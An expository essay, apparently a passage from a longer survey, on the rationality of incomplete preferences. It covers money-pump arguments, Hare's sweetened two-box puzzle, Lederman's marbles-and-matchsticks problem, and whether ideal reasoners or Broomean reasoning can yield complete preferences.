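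Suppose the graduate has the cycle and could end up with any of the three jobs at full pay, or with the legal job minus a pound. The legal job at full pay covers the legal job minus a pound, because she prefers the first to the second and prefers both to music. No option covers any of the three jobs at full pay, so the rule forbids only the legal job minus a pound. When strict preferences are transitive, as they are if she has a gap instead of a cycle, the rule permits exactly the maximal options.

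Thoma also objects that both preferences and categories can misrepresent what a person cares about. People usually begin deliberating with attitudes to particular features of their options, such as pay or pain, and form an overall preference only near the end. They can make mistakes along the way, and someone who wants more money might even come to prefer a job with lower pay to an otherwise identical one. Thoma thinks that instrumental rationality is ultimately about serving the attitudes people start with, which she calls partial attitudes.

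If Thoma is right, the instrumental view needs a small correction, because reasoning serves the attitudes behind our preferences. This doesn't obviously help defenders of completeness. The graduate's attitudes to pay and music may not determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other, though they do determine that she should avoid losing a pound for nothing.

Andreou and Thoma both assume that we can criticise a series of choices directly. Gustafsson's Rational Decomposition allows this only if at least one choice in the series is also irrational. *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* describes a possible counterexample from Sergio Tenenbaum. A person who means to write a book keeps doing other things until it is too late, though no single lapse made finishing impossible. Tenenbaum suggests that she has been irrational even though she did not act irrationally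 at any particular moment.

### Does incoherence give an agent a reason to change?

Even if losses don't show that anyone is irrational, they can put pressure on agents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this might happen. An incoherent agent may have an incentive to reform its preferences, the people or processes that produce agents may have an incentive to make them more coherent, and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage.

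Grace describes an assistant bot that agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. The bot upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't go to the classes. If the bot's only goal is for its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could invent some taste that would make these choices sensible.

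This pressure is an incentive rather than a norm, so it fits the cost-benefit answer. Grace says its strength depends on the drawbacks of reform. It evidently hasn't been strong enough to rid humans of preferences like Frieda's in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace also isn't sure that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between an apple and £1, and also between an apple and £2. She can trade £2 for an apple and then trade the apple for £1. This leaves her a pound poorer, but she found each trade acceptable, so it isn't clear that she should count the result as a loss. By repeating the trades, she could lose any sum. If everything else she cares about also has a price in pounds, her attitudes imply that all of it is worth the same. She could then conclude that it would be better to become more coherent, or just as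 easily that it would be better to become less so.

In practice, she would probably compare her starting position with her current one and notice that she has lost a pound and gained nothing. This answer is incomplete, because her trades imply that the two positions are equally good, and she needs a reason to trust the direct comparison instead. The partial attitudes Thoma describes may give her one, since her new position is worse in a respect she cares about and better in none.

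The puzzle doesn't arise for the graduate whose preferences have a gap. She prefers the legal job at full pay to the same job at a pound less, and no chain of preferences or indifferences leads her from the worse job back to the better one. She therefore has a clear reason to avoid the loss. She could do so by forming a preference between law and music, but there are other ways.

### What an instrumentalist can accept

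An instrumentalist, who thinks that reasoning only serves preferences, can accept the cost-benefit answer because it makes the value of a repair depend on what the agent wants. But an instrumentalist can't accept the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability as a further demand on preferences. If the graduate is certain that she will never meet the recruiter, repairing her preferences would bring her nothing she wants, and an instrumentalist has no other grounds for asking her to do it.

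The cost-benefit answer applies to cycles too, so a person with cyclic preferences may leave them alone if recruiters are rare enough. But this shows at most that it is rational not to repair her preferences, just as it may be rational not to repair her contradictory beliefs about the galaxy. To show that the preferences themselves are rational, an instrumentalist has to claim that preferences have no other standard to meet, as Broome's extreme Humeans believe.

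Critics of completeness who think cycles are always irrational need a different answer. They can accept Gustafsson's principle but deny that gaps ever force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality. It then doesn't help them that the recruiter is unlikely to come, because they have to show that the graduate could keep her pound if he did.

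## What do incomplete preferences permit when outcomes are uncertain?

Suppose the graduate has to choose between two closed boxes. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets the contract for the legal job (A) and which gets the contract for the clarinettist's job (B). She doesn't see which contract goes where, but she sees the person add a pound to the right box. Must she take the right box?

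The philosopher Caspar Hare asked this about two unnamed prizes, A and B, in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences. A scores (10, 0) and B scores (0, 10). Both functions give some weight to money, so an extra pound adds 1 to each score.

| | A is on the left | B is on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
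| Right box | (1, 11) | (11, 1) | (6, 6) |

Both functions give the right box a higher average value than the left. But however the coin landed, the two functions rank the boxes' contents in opposite orders, so she has a preferential gap between the prizes.

### Chances or states?

Two principles give opposite answers:

- Stochastic Dominance: a rational agent prefers gamble G to gamble H if, for every outcome X, G gives at least as high a chance as H of something at least as preferred as X, and for some outcome G gives a higher chance.
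- Statewise Maximality: if a rational agent can lack a preference for what G yields over what H yields in every state of the world, she can also lack a preference for G over H.

Each box gives the graduate a 50% chance of something at least as preferred as A and a 50% chance of something at least as preferred as B. Only the right box gives her a chance of A with the pound. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires her to prefer the right box, but Statewise Maximality does not.

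The case for Stochastic Dominance is that she should care about the prizes and her chances of getting them, not about which side of the coin goes with which prize. Hare compared the two boxes with a simpler game, in which a coin toss decides which prize goes into a single box and she can take the box with or without a pound. She should obviously take the pound, and her chances of each prize are the same as in the two-box game.

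The case for Statewise Maximality is that if she could look inside both boxes, she would have no preference between them, whatever she saw, and it seems odd that she must have one just because she can't look. A review of *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare's later book, gives an example with higher stakes. If you would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and another in two and a half, you may keep that attitude when you don't know which person is where.

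Hare turned these ideas into two theories. On prospectism, an agent may choose an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing her preferences. The right box's expected utility is higher by 1 on each of the graduate's utility functions, and on any weighted average of them, so she must take it. On deferentialism, she may use a different completion for each state, such as the first function if A is on the left and the second if B is on the left. The left box then has a utility of 10 in both states and the right box has a utility of 1, so she may take the left. Hare leaned towards prospectism. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) proposes a refinement that considers all the completions together.

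### The case for taking either box

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that a rational agent may take either box. They call an action competitive if its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative, however the world turns out. Their criterion, Competitiveness, is that a rational agent may always choose a competitive action. They think any adequate theory of choice must meet this criterion, though they don't offer a complete theory themselves.

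They apply it only when the agent's choice doesn't affect which state she is in. Otherwise someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that she'll either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases she would rather not spend the time in a shelter.

Bales and colleagues think Hare's comparison with the single box fails. With one box, the graduate prefers the prize with the pound whatever the prize is, but with two boxes, there is no state in which she prefers what the right box holds. They conclude that a rational person may treat the two games differently even though her chances are the same in both.

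They add that prospectism is strangely sensitive to those chances. Suppose A goes into the right box only if a die lands on six. This change makes no difference in the game with one box, where she should still take the pound, but in the game with two boxes prospectism now permits her to take the left box.

With the graduate's numbers, we can work out where this change happens. Let p be the chance that A is on the right. According to her first function, the right box is worth 1 + 10p and the left is worth 10 − 10p, so the right box is better if p is above 0.45. According to her second function, it is better if p is below 0.55. Between those values she must take the right box, and outside them she may take either. (The range shrinks if we allow completions on which the pound matters less in comparison with the difference between the jobs.)

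This sensitivity seems reasonable. If the right box almost certainly holds the clarinettist's job, choosing between the boxes is almost the same as choosing between law and music, and a pound doesn't settle that choice.

Hare had also argued that the pound is a reason to take the right box and that she has no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues reply with a case in which a charity offers you boxes containing a voucher for suits or for casual clothes:

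| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher, a suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a dollar |
| Left box | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit voucher |

The two boxes give you the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, but only the right box contains the dollar. Suppose, though, that you would far rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything that includes the suit voucher. Then you should take the left box, because only the left box might contain both the casual voucher and a suit.

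This example shows that we shouldn't add up reasons item by item when the items affect each other's value. Stochastic Dominance compares whole prizes and doesn't favour the right box here, so the example isn't a counterexample to it. The graduate's pound also doesn't change the value of anything else in her box.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Gustafsson thinks rationality forbids gaps, but Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that if it allowed them, the graduate would have to take the right box.

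Critics of deference doubt that an agent may always adopt an attitude she knows she would have if she were fully informed. Suppose one gamble gives her the legal job plus a pound if a fair coin lands heads, and only the job if it lands tails. A second gamble adds the pound on tails instead. She knows that once she saw the coin, she would prefer the gamble that gave her the pound, but she should be indifferent between them now. Defenders of deference therefore have to explain why she may defer to a lack of preference but not to a lack of indifference.

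They could say that she may defer only when she knows exactly which of the four attitudes she would have. In the example with the extra pound, she knows she would prefer one of the gambles but doesn't know which. With the two boxes, she knows she would have a gap. This restriction isn't obviously arbitrary, and Francis and Gustafsson's examples don't refute it.

Miriam Schoenfield argues that decision theory should help us get outcomes we prefer. On this argument, the graduate need not take the right box if she is certain that it won't give her a prize she prefers to the one in the left box.

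One way to develop this thought is to compare options only in the states where she prefers one outcome to the other. But this rule leads to cycles. In the following table, A+ is the legal job with the extra pound, and the three states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 gives her a better outcome than Gamble 2 in state 1, and she has a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so she must prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. By the same reasoning, she must prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1.

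Bales and colleagues find plausible a stronger version of their criterion, which requires an agent to choose a competitive action when some of her options are competitive and others aren't. That version produces the same cycle when she faces these gambles two at a time. Competitiveness itself doesn't produce the cycle, because it never requires her to choose any particular option.

Francis and Gustafsson would rather look at the considerations behind the graduate's preferences, such as pay and fulfilment. Taking the right box instead of the left changes her scores on the two functions by (−9, +11) if A is on the left and by (+11, −9) if it is on the right. On average she gains 1 on each. She has no overall preference between the prizes in either state, but the considerations behind her preferences still favour the right box.

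### Swapping prizes between states

Francis and Gustafsson also argue for the right box directly. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her X on heads and Y on tails and a gamble that gives her the reverse. They assume she is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about.

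Let C be a job that is worse than both A and B in every such respect. The graduate is then coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble swaps C with either A or B from the gamble above it and keeps the prize in the remaining state. According to Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, she can ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome. She is therefore indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between Gambles 1 and 4. Those two differ only in that A and B are swapped, so she must be coin-flip indifferent between A and B.

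She is therefore indifferent between the left box and a third box that holds the right box's contract without the pound. She prefers the right box to the third box, because the right box holds the same contract and a pound more. So she prefers the right box to the left.

This argument is hard to reject without giving up the Sure-Thing Principle, transitivity, or the idea that which side of a coin wins which prize doesn't matter when the prizes are easy to compare. But it doesn't show that she can compare law with the clarinet, because each can be better than a terrible job in its own way, with no common scale for how much better.

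### Marbles and matchsticks

Harvey Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a puzzle that doesn't depend on which prize goes with which state. Mira, a collector, always wants more marbles and more matchsticks, but her preferences are incomplete when she has to trade one for the other. She doesn't prefer gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles to keeping what she has, nor does she prefer keeping what she has. The same goes for gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. At these small quantities, each extra marble matters to her as much as the previous one, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk.

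In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these two trades she makes. Should she prefer playing it to keeping what she has? If we write matchsticks first and marbles second, the trades are (4, −2) and (−2, 4), and keeping what she has is (0, 0). On average she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept if it were certain. But she will get one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

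Lederman at first thought that this just showed that averages can mislead. He changed his mind because of an argument that takes averages only in games where the prizes differ in one kind of object:

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
2. So she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
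3. Improve two of the prizes, by giving her four marbles when she loses four matchsticks and four matchsticks when she loses four marbles. The prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she prefers this game to (0, 0).
4. Two of these prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), include four marbles. An even chance of either is worth (−2, 4) to her. The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), include four matchsticks, and an even chance of either is worth (4, −2).
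5. So she is indifferent between the improved game and the Hard Game.
6. Therefore she prefers the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

Steps 2 and 5 rely on Independence. The conclusion conflicts with what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. If Mira doesn't care about gambling for its own sake, it's hard to see what could explain her preference between the gambles except a preference between their prizes.

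The graduate showed the same pattern when she preferred a coin toss between law and the clarinet to the opera house job. Her preference looks unremarkable when represented with a set of utility functions, but Lederman's puzzle suggests that it needs a defence.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that the puzzle doesn't depend on Mira's unusual tastes either. Much the same conflict arises if extra marbles matter less and less to her, if she dislikes risk when only one kind of object is at stake, or if she would accept a generous enough trade. His proofs do require gaps in her preferences both when she gains matchsticks but loses marbles and when she gains marbles but loses matchsticks.

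Mira also provides a new objection to Statewise Maximality. Suppose she can play one of two games on the same coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick game | Lose 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks |
| Marble game | Lose 2 marbles | Gain 4 marbles |

On average, the matchstick game gains her nothing and the marble game gains her a marble, so she should prefer the marble game. But she plausibly has a gap between the games' results on heads and another between their results on tails. Statewise Maximality therefore allows her to lack a preference between the games. So does the restricted rule of deference, since she knows she would have a gap if she saw how the coin landed.

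Deferentialism fares even worse, because it permits Mira to turn down a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks or lose her one. She can use a function on which each matchstick is worth 0.001 for the state in which she wins, and one on which it is worth 0.999 for the state in which she loses. The toss then has an expected value of about −0.45.

### Should Mira play?

Someone who keeps Independence has to say that Mira must prefer the Hard Game. Her preference then depends on a feature of the whole game rather than on a preference for any of its prizes. Lederman calls this a fetish, though he allows that some fetishes are harmless.

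He thinks that one might be harmless if Mira's options have a complete ranking and it is only vague what the ranking is, as Broome believes about value. Suppose a matchstick is worth a and a marble b, where both are positive but it is vague how large they are. The two trades are worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. These add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one trade is a gain whatever a and b are, and the Hard Game is worth a + b on average. It can therefore be definite that the game is better than what she has without being definite which trade is. But someone who believes there are genuine gaps in the ranking, and not just vagueness, can't use this explanation.

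Francis and Gustafsson's explanation doesn't rely on vagueness. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with an even chance of two other jobs, one paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and holidays linearly, they say, you'd presumably prefer the certain job because it offers more of both than the gamble does on average, even if you don't prefer it to either of the other jobs. They direct the accusation of fetishism at Negative Dominance instead, saying that it makes people care about overall rankings rather than the considerations behind them.

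This example identifies what could justify Mira's preference. The things she cares about favour the game, even though her overall preferences between its prizes and what she has don't. But the example won't persuade someone who already doubts that she should go by averages, since it relies on averages too.

Lederman doubts that an appeal of this kind works for marbles and matchsticks as it would for people, who have interests of their own. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine two people who could each lead an artist's life or a banker's life, where neither life is better than the other. In one lottery, a coin decides which person becomes the artist and which the banker. In another, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and bankers on tails.

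The second lottery seems better for each person, because it offers the same chances with an improved artist's life. But each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it isn't better overall. Tarsney and colleagues take this as an argument against incomparability in value, but add that people who still believe in incomparability would do best to reject Negative Dominance. Their argument concerns value rather than preference, but it weakens the idea that a better gamble must have a better possible outcome.

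### Lederman's new theory

Lederman also develops a theory for people who want to keep Negative Dominance. It gives up Independence and includes two other principles:

- Good Expectations: if an agent who values things as Mira does can rank every pair of prizes in a gamble, she is indifferent between the gamble and its average.
- Stochastic Dominance, as in the case of the two boxes.

If a coin toss would either give Mira four of each object or take away two of each, she can rank the outcomes, so she values the toss at its average, a gain of one of each, and plays. She can't rank the outcomes in the Hard Game, so Good Expectations doesn't apply to it. Lederman proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance and with incomplete preferences like Mira's. An agent who follows the theory takes the right box in Hare's game and can still decline the Hard Game.

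Lederman's theory has to reject step 2 or step 5 of the argument about the die, and he finds neither option appealing. He thinks step 5 is the more plausible one to reject, but he can't explain why Independence should fail there. Some people reject Independence because they think it is rational to avoid risk, but that explanation doesn't apply here because Mira is neutral about risk. Lederman is undecided between his theory and Independence.

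### Is this an argument for completeness?

People with complete preferences can satisfy Independence, Negative Dominance and the rule about averages together. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2021) also presents an impossibility result for agents who respond to sweetening as the graduate does: no decision theory for them can meet a handful of plausible constraints. We might conclude that rationality forbids gaps in preferences.

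Lederman thinks his puzzle is some, but not strong, evidence for completeness. Suppose Mira knows that neither the trade nor her present position is better for her, that they aren't equally good, and that nothing else is at stake. If we told her to form a preference or become indifferent, she could reasonably ask why. Lederman infers that rationality requires complete preferences only if every option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. So the puzzle supports this requirement only as far as it supports the claim that all options compare in value in one of these ways.

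He doubts that trouble in comparing gambles tells us much about whether their outcomes have a complete ranking. It's easy to say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more and much harder to say which of two casino bets is, but we don't infer from this that anything is wrong with how we value the bills.

This reply is more convincing about value than about preferences. Value may not need to guide anyone's choices, but the graduate has to choose between jobs without knowing how they will turn out. If gaps between outcomes force her to give up a plausible principle about gambles, that is a real drawback. It isn't a contradiction, though, because she can keep her gaps by giving up either Negative Dominance or Independence, and there is a consistent theory for each option.

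### From prizes to gambles

Agents with the same gaps between prizes can disagree about both games:

| Approach | The two boxes | The Hard Game |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise over a set of utility functions | Must take the right box | Must play |
| Lederman's new theory | Must take the right box | May decline |
| Competitiveness | May take either box | May decline |

If reasoning exists only to serve preferences, we might expect an agent's preferences to settle which approach she should follow. They do settle what she should do with Hare's single box. Whatever is inside, she prefers it with the pound, so refusing the pound serves none of her preferences.

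Her preferences between law and the clarinet don't settle what she should do with two boxes. She could serve those preferences by seeking the best chances of the prizes she prefers, or by seeking a prize she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had, and the preferences don't determine which she should do. So even if rationality permits gaps in her preferences between outcomes, she needs a further principle to extend those preferences to gambles.

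An extreme Humean could reply that she may also have preferences between gambles, and that these should be taken as given in reasoning. But then she could also rationally refuse the pound in the one-box game if she preferred to. Anyone who thinks that refusal would be irrational already accepts some constraint on how preferences between gambles fit with preferences between prizes.

We would still need such a constraint even if her preferences between outcomes were complete. Frieda, who took the certain million dollars, ranks sums of money completely, but we need a principle to decide whether her attitude to risk is rational. Incomplete preferences add a separate problem, because even someone as neutral about risk as Mira can't tell from her preferences between prizes whether to play the Hard Game.

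## Would an ideal reasoner have complete preferences?

An ideal reasoner has unlimited time, memory and computation. In the 2024 exchange on LessWrong, the first commenter accepted that people and businesses might have preference gaps but thought ideal reasoning was different. Whether the commenter is right depends on what causes the gaps.

### What unlimited thought would change

The graduate has no preference between tuning pianos in Cork and working as a notary in Leeds, because she has never thought about either. She also has no preference between two pension schemes, because she only cares which pays more and would need a week with a spreadsheet to find out. An ideal reasoner would already have considered every pair of jobs and done every calculation, so it wouldn't have gaps like these.

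An ideal reasoner might still lack evidence. If nobody knows whether the orchestra will keep its funding, the graduate can't work it out by thinking harder. Gilboa and colleagues model such gaps with a range of probabilities, and extra computing power wouldn't narrow the range. An ideal reasoner could settle on one probability anyway, but it would need some reason to choose that number over nearby ones.

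The case is hardest when she knows exactly what both careers would be like. Unlimited thought would uncover a hidden ranking if she had one, but if she has no way of weighing music against money, more time won't give her anything to calculate. Whether the gap in her preferences is resolvable depends on whether she could close it, even arbitrarily.

In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter, Said Achmiz, gives two examples of preferences that an agent forms only when a choice arises. In the first, an agent has no preference between A and B until it has to choose. It then tosses a coin, prefers A on heads and B on tails, and keeps that preference from then on. In the second, a person faces a choice she has never considered, and sees at once that evaluating it fully would take more effort than she is willing to spend. She relies on rules of thumb, things she already knows and perhaps a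 little research. Her preference then depends on which rules come to mind, which facts are easy to find, and what has happened in her life so far. Achmiz concludes that no realistic observer could model her as having complete preferences, although a being that could see all of space and time might.

An ideal reasoner could be in the first situation, because the agent there may toss the coin after it has finished thinking. It wouldn't be in the second if the only obstacle were the time or effort that thinking takes.

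The all-seeing being also might not find complete preferences. Perhaps it would see that the graduate will choose law on Tuesday after lunch with a cheerful solicitor, and that she would have chosen music on Monday. It would then know what she'd prefer in each situation, but she may not prefer either career now.

Tossing a separate coin for every pair is risky too. Suppose the graduate tosses one coin to choose a preference between the original legal job (A) and the clarinettist's job (B), and another for the better-paid legal job (A+) and B. There is a one in four chance that she ends up preferring A to B and B to A+. Since she already prefers A+ to A, her preferences would then form a cycle. An ideal reasoner that filled its gaps by tossing coins would have to check each result against its existing preferences.

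### Gustafsson's calculator

Wedgwood doubted that human beings could have the infinitely many preferences that the standard theorems require. Gustafsson answers this kind of worry by suggesting that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y in your mind if you were to compare them. The ranking has to be psychologically real, but it needn't exist before you make the comparison. A calculator uses a fairly small algorithm to produce each sum on request, without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. Completeness likewise requires only that a person be able to produce each ranking when needed. Gustafsson adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern originally took the axiom to mean that you can tell which of two alternatives you prefer when somebody puts them in front of you.

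This seems to answer the objection about infinity. It also helps with Aumann's hypothetical choices, since the graduate can be disposed to rank two jobs that nobody will ever offer her. But it doesn't show that she has such an algorithm, or that she ought to have one.

Addition is also a convenient example because 7 + 5 is 12 whether or not anyone calculates it, so two calculators that work properly will agree on the sum. Two flawless procedures for comparing law with the clarinet might not agree.

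Suppose the graduate can choose by imagining what she would regret at sixty, which leads her to music, or by imagining an ordinary Tuesday in each job, which leads her to law. Both methods use only true information and things she cares about, and she can't find a mistake in either. Whichever method she uses then seems to create her preference rather than discover one she already had. The pension schemes are different, because every sound method will give the same answer about them.

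Gustafsson's definition doesn't distinguish discovering a preference from creating one. If the graduate would always use the method about regret, she is already disposed to rank music higher, so she already prefers it. Suppose instead that when she is stuck, she silently counts the letters in the employers' names and ranks the job with the longer name higher. She is still disposed to produce a particular ranking, so it seems she had a preference before she started counting. If she would toss a fair coin, she has no such disposition, so she has a gap. Yet neither counting letters nor tossing a coin has anything to do with what she wants from a career.

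Gustafsson could reasonably reply that counting letters gives her a way to pick a job, not a genuine ranking. But he would then need to say what makes a ranking genuine and show that a person always has a procedure for producing one.

The disposition must also be fairly stable. A calculator whose answer to the same sum changed with the weather wouldn't be adding. If the graduate's ranking of the two careers depends on whom she had lunch with, there may be no single ranking she would produce by comparing them.

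### Can she reason her way to a preference?

Broome objects that people who write about rationality often describe its requirements and take it for granted that anyone who knows a requirement can reason her way to satisfying it. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, use a mathematical model to investigate when this assumption is true.

For Broome, rationality depends on how your attitudes fit together at a given time. Reasoning is a conscious process in which some of your attitudes cause you to form a new one, by a rule that seems right to you. You can reason with preferences as well as beliefs. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras, 2022) gives the example of someone who would rather cycle than walk, and rather walk than drive, and concludes that she would rather cycle than drive.

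In the model, a person's mind is a set C of attitudes. A rule has a set of premises P and a conclusion c. If C contains every attitude in P, the person adds c to C. She applies her rules until none of them adds anything. Because Broome thinks of reasoning as explicit and conscious, rules can add attitudes but never remove them, and they can't use the absence of an attitude as a premise. Indifference is an attitude, but a gap is the absence of any preference or indifference, so the graduate can't reason from her gap.

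Dietrich and colleagues then ask which requirements such a reasoner can satisfy, whatever attitudes she starts with.

| Requirement | Example | Can she reason her way to it? |
|---|---|---|
| If you have certain attitudes, have a certain other one | If you prefer law to music and music to teaching, prefer law to teaching | Yes, and she can do so without becoming inconsistent |
| Don't have all of certain attitudes together | Don't have a preference cycle | No, because she can't remove an attitude by reasoning |
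| Have at least one of certain attitudes | Prefer law, prefer music or be indifferent | Only with rules that make some consistent people inconsistent |

The simplest way to satisfy completeness is to adopt a rule with no premises, such as "always come to prefer law to music". Suppose a person already prefers music to teaching and teaching to law, but has no attitude about how law compares with music. Following the rule would fill that gap but make her preferences cyclic, because she would then prefer law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law.

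The rule "always become indifferent" would make the graduate indifferent between B and each version of the legal job, which conflicts with her preference for A+ over A.

No cleverer set of rules avoids the problem, as we can see from a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose some set of rules always leaves a person with an attitude to law and music, and never makes a consistent person inconsistent.
2. Apply the rules to someone who has no attitudes at all. They must give her a preference one way or the other, or indifference. Let's say they give her a preference for law.
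3. The rules never depend on the absence of an attitude, so having more attitudes at the start can't stop anyone from reaching the same conclusion. The rules therefore give everyone a preference for law.
4. But some people start out with a consistent set of attitudes that includes a preference for music. The rules make them inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

The same argument works if the rules in step 2 produce a preference for music or indifference.

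The obstacle to complete preferences comes from Broome's account of what reasoning is, not from a shortage of time or memory, because the theorem covers even reasoners with infinitely many rules who carry on until there is nothing left to conclude. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can start from the absence of an attitude. An ideal reasoner that could inspect its own mind might follow the rule "if you have no attitude to X and Y, form one that fits everything you already prefer". That rule would leave it with complete preferences, but it often wouldn't determine which ones.

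### Does it matter if reasoning can't get her there?

If people ought to satisfy a requirement, presumably they can. Dietrich and colleagues think this poses a problem for theorists who treat completeness as a norm. If the graduate cannot reason from her attitudes to a particular preference, one might doubt that rationality requires her to have some preference without determining which. They mention that the philosopher Daniel Hausman would drop completeness as a requirement of rationality, but they add that this would mean major changes to the theory of choice.

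But this argument could prove too much. A person can't remove a preference cycle by Broome's kind of reasoning either, and most critics of completeness think cycles are irrational. Broome answers that automatic processes often remove inconsistencies when reasoning can't. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning might help these processes. Someone might reason herself out of the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude fades, or reason her way to a new attitude that displaces an old one.

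Automatic processes could fill gaps too. The graduate might wake up one morning wanting to be a musician. So a critic who uses unachievability against completeness needs to explain why help from automatic processes counts for cycles but not for gaps. Perhaps it is because attitudes in a cycle conflict with each other, while a gap involves no conflict. That may well be right, but then the argument against completeness relies on this difference rather than on the theorem.

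### Choosing a conclusion

Dietrich and Staras drop the model's assumption that a person's attitudes and rules determine what she will conclude. Suppose you intend to visit Venice and believe that you can get there only by boat or by train, and that the two are equally good. You can reason your way to intending to take the boat or to intending to take the train. Dietrich and Staras say that people often face such choices, including when they can't compare the available means.

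When your reasons support taking a boat and taking a train equally well, it's surprisingly hard to explain how you avoid forming both intentions. On one of their proposals, you reason only as far as a broad intention to take one or the other. An automatic process then selects one, much as a shopper who means to buy a bottle of wine may find herself reaching for the one on the left. The graduate could accept a job in the same way. She would reason only as far as intending to take one of the two offers, and a process other than reasoning would select which, so she wouldn't need a preference between them.

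Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, say that if reasoning can include choices like these, a person could reason her way to completeness after all. But Dietrich and Staras stress that a chosen conclusion is optional, so your other attitudes don't entail it. An ideal reasoner could therefore draw every conclusion its attitudes entail and still have gaps in its preferences, and it would have to make choices to fill them all.

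A more modest requirement looks hard to reject. Dietrich and colleagues use a rule on which, if you believe that certain options are available, rank some of them above all the others and are indifferent among those, you must intend one of them. The rule applies to Buridan's ass, which is indifferent between two bales of hay and starves because it doesn't form an intention to eat either. It doesn't apply to the graduate, because she ranks neither job above the other and isn't indifferent between them.

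In their version of the standard theory, this can't happen to a rational person, because the theory also requires complete preferences. For someone with incomplete preferences, we could reword the rule so that she must intend a maximal option. She would then have to decide, but wouldn't have to form a preference first.

### Another meaning of "complete"

*Abstract rationality* also describes a logical condition called completeness, which is easy to confuse with the axiom about preferences. A mind's set of attitudes C is complete in this logical sense if some subset C′ of it is rational. Making the mind rational might require removing attitudes, but it wouldn't require adding any. Someone who prefers law to music and also prefers music to law can be logically complete, because she may only need to drop one of those preferences to be rational.

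Every rational person is logically complete by definition, but she may still have preference gaps. If rationality permits a person to have no preferences or beliefs at all, then someone with none is logically complete. A slightly stricter theory might require her only to believe tautologies and to be indifferent between each option and itself. The graduate could meet both requirements and still neither prefer one of law and the clarinet nor be indifferent between them. Dietrich and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that many people regard complete preferences as a convenient assumption and not as a requirement of rationality.

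### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists have found that people's choices between the same two options often depend on context. Many economists treat these variations as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this picture is psychologically and philosophically problematic.

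Suppose the graduate tends to accept whichever job the recruiter mentions first. An economist who wants to correct for this will ask what she would choose if the order had no effect on her. That question has an answer if she has a definite preference for law that the order sometimes hides, but it may have none if she has a gap. With a gap, the order still isn't a good reason to choose either job, but she has to choose somehow, and she doesn't prefer the job she turns down. Dietrich and colleagues credit Infante and colleagues with the view that it isn't irrational to rely on automatic processes in such a case, even when their results depend on context.

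Removing someone's errors doesn't by itself supply the preferences she lacks. Without her fatigue, ignorance and bad arithmetic, the graduate might still not have a ranking of every career. The claim that an ideal reasoner would have complete preferences can again rest on assuming that she would. To support it, we would need to describe how error-free reasoning produces complete, context-free preferences. Dietrich and colleagues say that behavioural economists often assume without question that slow, deliberate thought can create fully rational preferences, and don't explain how.

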